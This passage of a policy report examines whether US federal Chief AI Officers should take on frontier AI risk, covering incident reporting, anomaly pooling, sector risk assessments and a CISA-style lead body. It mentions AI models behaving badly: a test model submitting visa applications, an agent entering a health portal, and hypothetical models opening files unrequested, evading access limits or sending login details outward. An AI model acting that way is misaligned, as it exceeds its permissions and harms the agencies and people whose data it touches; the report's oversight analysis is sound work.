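The White House is working on a reporting system for developers. Clayton's task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its report is due 120 days later, on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build a system for AI laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

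The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The leaders' first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on "model control and accountability" and other subjects.

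A legal duty to report would probably need a new law. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin counted at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If they all backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs of support on that scale for mandatory incident reports to Congress, though he is less sure of it than of support for measures against the theft of model weights.

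Even with a law, the system might take years to set up. In 2022 Congress directed CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA was still writing the detailed rules three years later.

Federal agencies could report too, if OMB required each CAIO to tell a central body when a model the agency uses behaves abnormally. This option was also constructed for this report. M-25-21 already requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for unforeseen circumstances and for changes after deployment, but it does not require them to pool what they find.

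A central body would notice patterns that no single agency could. Suppose twenty agencies rent the same model, and each normally sees one odd event a month, such as the model opening a file nobody asked it to open. Then an update doubles the rate. An agency that sees two events in a month learns little, because at the old rate it would see two or more in about one month out of four by chance. The central body would count about 40 events when it expected 20. If the events are independent, chance would produce a total that high less than once in ten thousand months.

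The hard part is defining "abnormal". When the benefits agency's model puts a wrong date in 4,800 medical summaries, those are ordinary mistakes that the agency should fix itself. Reporting them all would make the few important events hard to find. A workable rule might cover actions that nobody requested, attempts to get around access limits, and sudden changes in behaviour after an update.

Agency staff could make these reports without clearances, though some analysts at the centre would need them to exchange information with the NSA. The centre would also need reports from agencies' security staff, because outsiders' AI agents may appear on a government website and the CAIO might not be told. CISA already receives agencies' reports of security incidents, and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) could examine the model. A single intake point for both kinds of report would be better than leaving agencies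 to guess which office to notify.

### Risk assessments for each sector

The government has already tried having agencies study AI risk in the sectors they oversee. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the agencies with a lead role in protecting critical infrastructure to assess how AI could make their sectors more vulnerable to failures and attacks. They had to send the first assessments to the Department of Homeland Security by 29 January 2024 and update them at least yearly.

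GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the agencies met the deadline, but none of their assessments fully met the auditors' criteria. This was partly because Homeland Security's guidance did not require agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely it was. GAO called on the department to improve the guidance.

An invented example shows why both measurements are essential. Suppose the Energy Department compares two risks to the electricity grid. Errors in utilities' own forecasting software leave 10,000 customers without power for four hours, six times a year, for a total of 240,000 customer-hours. An attack aided by a frontier model would leave 3 million customers without power for 72 hours, or 216 million customer-hours. If the chance of such an attack is one in 200 each year, the expected annual loss is 1.08 million customer-hours, more than four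 times the loss from software errors. If the chance is one in 2,000, it is 108,000 customer-hours, less than half the loss from software errors.

To choose between those probabilities, the department would need to know what current models can do, and testers at the NSA and CAISI are more likely to know that. Expected loss is also an incomplete guide, since a three-day winter blackout can kill people in a way that many short ones would not. But the department could not start to debate the risk without measuring harm or probability.

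Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, days before the second round was due, so the agencies never had to show whether they could do better. Homeland Security had published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. It sets out roles for AI developers and users in sectors such as energy and water. The department promised the framework would bring benefits "if adopted and implemented by the stakeholders", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*.

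A president could bring the assessments back by order. OMB could not restore them through M-25-21, which covers only agencies' own use of AI. Putting CAIOs in charge of the assessments is an option constructed for this report, and probably a poor one. In 2024 OMB asked the officers to share relevant information with colleagues working on major AI policy, which is about the right level of involvement. The engineers and regulators who know the power grid should lead, and they should have clearances to see intelligence about attackers. A CAIO could contribute by explaining how AI systems fail.

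The assessments would not restrain a developer unless a regulator already had power over it, and no sector regulator has general power over frontier models. They could still reduce the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a shift in policy from protecting particular assets to keeping whole systems working, by making any single component less critical. An electricity company that can restore supply by hand is better protected against any attacker, including one using a model that no American official has tested.

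### The officers' council as coordinator

OMB could put frontier risk on the agenda of the Chief AI Officer Council. Besides CAIOs, the council includes representatives of the White House science office and of Clayton's intelligence office. The task force could therefore reach the CAIOs through the council, though no public account mentions anyone using it for this purpose.

OMB could use the council's existing mandate for the shared files on frontier models or the definition of abnormal behaviour. A presidential order would be a safer basis for anything that concerns developers or the wider public. No one appears to have proposed giving the council a role in frontier risk, so this option too was constructed for this report.

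Coordinators need practice before an incident. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said that agencies could no longer respond to massive cyber incidents with "emails and phone calls and PDF files", according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, 'empower CISOs'*. He had gathered more than 60 security leaders from civilian agencies for a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency to find gaps in their plans. Some improvements from the exercise were already under way. The CAIO Council could run a similar exercise in which a model used by twenty agencies starts to misbehave.

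Relying on the council for more than that would be a mistake. M-25-21 gave it no staff or budget of its own, and most of its members have other jobs. Some may lack the clearances to discuss the most useful test results. The council will also lapse on 3 April 2030, five years after M-25-21, unless OMB extends it. OMB chairs the council and is also urging agencies to adopt AI faster.

### A lead body with officers inside agencies

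Federal cybersecurity already works through a central body with a contact in each agency. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, each agency protects its own systems and has a senior information security officer. OMB oversees policy, and the Department of Homeland Security can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. CISA, which Congress established within the department in 2018, issues these directives.

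In December 2020, after hackers hid a back door in SolarWinds network software, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back the next day. In October 2026 it gave agencies days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to a headline on Federal News Network. CISA also runs a programme that gives agencies security tools and dashboards, so officers get practical help along with the orders.

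Under a similar arrangement for AI, testers at the lead body might find that a new version of a model sometimes sends login details to outside addresses when it has access to files. The lead body would tell agencies to cut that version off from the internet within two days. Each CAIO would find every use of that version, have programme and security staff make the change, and report back. If a programme cannot run without internet access, its CAIO would ask for an exception and propose another safeguard.

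CAIOs could not carry out such an order today because the yearly inventories don't list the models. The lead body would need a current register of models for its directives to be of much use.

CISA's directives bind agencies but not software companies, so CISA could order agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' products but could not control how SolarWinds built them. An AI body with the same legal authority could protect a benefits agency's files but not the developer's other customers. It would need a law covering developers to see models before release, demand information and order a delay.

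This report constructed the option of a lead body that uses CAIOs in this way. No one else appears to have proposed it, although others have suggested parts of it. In 2024 the privacy lawyer Jules Polonetsky told Axios that the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could help set standards for agencies if it had proper funding. The Future of Life Institute wants the government to be able to block a dangerous release, and the FRONTIER Act may offer a way to create that power.

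This option would also be the most expensive. If each of the 24 large agencies needed two specialists with clearances in addition to the testers, at $200,000 a year each including benefits, the specialists would cost $9.6 million a year, or $400,000 per agency. That is more than the $270,000 that agencies seeking AI money requested on average for the CAIO's office in 2025. A serious incident would cost far more, but agencies would have to find the money in budgets that don't now provide it.

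### The Atomic Energy Commission

A lead body's place in government matters almost as much as its powers. Sanger and Volz contrast the government's light approach to AI with the institutions Washington created to manage nuclear danger, including the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission is an awkward model, because Congress abolished it over the conflict between its duties to promote nuclear power and to license reactors.

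Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and in 1954 gave it the tasks of both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts publicly doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department.

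The split did not remove the problem at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had taken over much of the commission's staff. Even so, the regulator could grant or refuse licences for reactors. Separating the promotion of AI from its oversight inside agencies would not give the overseers a similar power, since no one licenses frontier models.

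The same concern applies to the possible homes for a lead body on AI. OMB promotes the use of AI in government. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies sell their products, and the centre's new name begins with "Advancing Innovation". The NSA has the best hackers, but it also has a use for models good at hacking. CISA has less of a conflict because its main job is defence, but it knows less about biological weapons or how developers train models. An independent commission would have fewer conflicts, but Congress would need to create it and find the staff.

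### AI officers in other countries

Several other governments also have AI officers, but none of the four most obvious comparisons appears to give them a duty on frontier risk.

In its May 2025 guidelines on buying and using generative AI, Japan's Digital Agency told ministries to appoint chief AI officers. A separate AI Safety Institute works on evaluating advanced models. In November 2025, Australia announced chief AI officers for its public service, to lead AI adoption in their agencies, and its own AI Safety Institute. Dubai named 22 chief AI officers for government bodies in June 2024 as part of a plan to spread the use of AI.

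South Korea comes closest to a full system, but its ministries' AI officers deal only with their ministries' own work. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives safety duties to developers of the very largest models, and the science ministry is responsible for enforcing them. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same figure Biden used for company reports.

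These governments divided the work the same way as the United States, under different laws. That is some evidence that the division is sensible, although they may have copied one another. The problem is also international. A chief AI officer in Australia's health department could not have made OpenAI report its agent's entry into the health portal any sooner, but a treaty or an agreement between testing institutes might have.

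M-25-21 lets CAIOs represent their agencies in "international bodies". But that duty concerns the agency's own AI activities, and an officer would not have authority to negotiate about another country's models.

### Objections

Most CAIOs are unqualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. This is a strong objection to having each agency test models, but a weaker one to a reporting duty or a lead body, because an officer does not need to understand an attack to know which office uses a model and switch it off. An agency's security officer can likewise install a patch without being able to find the flaw. A CAIO would still have to know enough to recognise a strange event, and many agencies have lost the staff who could help.

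People who care about rights have a stronger objection, which is that an officer's time is limited and a rogue AI agent gets more attention from a deputy secretary than an unfair fraud screen does. Even a short extra check on every use would mean fewer ordinary reviews each year. Supporters of a wider role could reply that shared files would save time and that a central body should pay for the specialists. That reply works only if the money comes first. If OMB added the duties and promised the money later, claimants would probably face slower reviews.

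A broad mandate on catastrophic risk would also pull the officers' attention away from their existing job. In M-24-10, OMB said that a primary role of the CAIO at a large agency must be the agency's use of AI specifically, rather than data or IT in general, because it wanted to keep the job from becoming a minor part of a chief information officer's duties.

Others object that CAIOs would have no power over developers, so the new duties would be for show. A memorandum cannot give them that power, and its absence is the main reason four of the five arrangements in the table leave so many needs unmet. Security officers have no power over foreign hackers either, yet they make agencies safer. However, a security officer's job is to protect one agency, so the comparison supports giving CAIOs duties that protect agencies, but not calling those duties control of frontier risk.

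The administration may also object that new questions and reports would add bureaucracy. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, officials wanted CAIOs to promote AI instead of "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The task force's interest in incident reporting suggests that the White House might accept some of this work if it came from Clayton rather than OMB, but the task force's leaders have so far directed their demands at companies.

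### Leaving the post as it is

The first argument against extending the officers' duties is that some agencies had still not accounted for their safeguards for high-impact AI months after the April 2026 deadline. Adding frontier risk to the officers' work could cause further delays.

A narrow post also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If the fraud screen wrongly stops a person's payments, Congress can ask the CAIO whether the agency tested it. If the CAIO also "coordinated frontier risk" and a model from a developer's test network damaged a power company, the officer would have to answer for something the agency could neither see nor stop. Other officials could blame the CAIO instead of explaining why nobody had the authority to act.

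Politics adds to this worry because a president or OMB could add duties for CAIOs in a few months, while a law that binds developers has to survive a filibuster and probably a veto. Adding duties would let officials announce a frontier policy without restricting developers any more than before. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Voters who want this might accept a new title in each department as progress, at least until the next incident.

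The opposite argument is that agencies need better information for their own protection, whatever Congress decides. If the benefits agency doesn't know which model reads its claimants' medical records, it cannot act on an NSA warning about that model. An officer who kept a current list of models, reported unexplained actions to one place and took urgent calls from the testers would still be managing the agency's own use of AI. OMB could assign those three tasks under its present authority, and they would cost far less than a full frontier role.

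Chief AI officers (CAIOs) could also prepare for a stronger oversight system by building a register of models and naming a contact in each agency. A future lead body would need both on its first day, just as CISA needs to know whom to call about a flaw in PHP. This work would take little of a CAIO's week at a small agency. At a department with hundreds of AI uses, OMB would have to decide which reviews could wait while someone built the register, or ask Congress to fund another employee.
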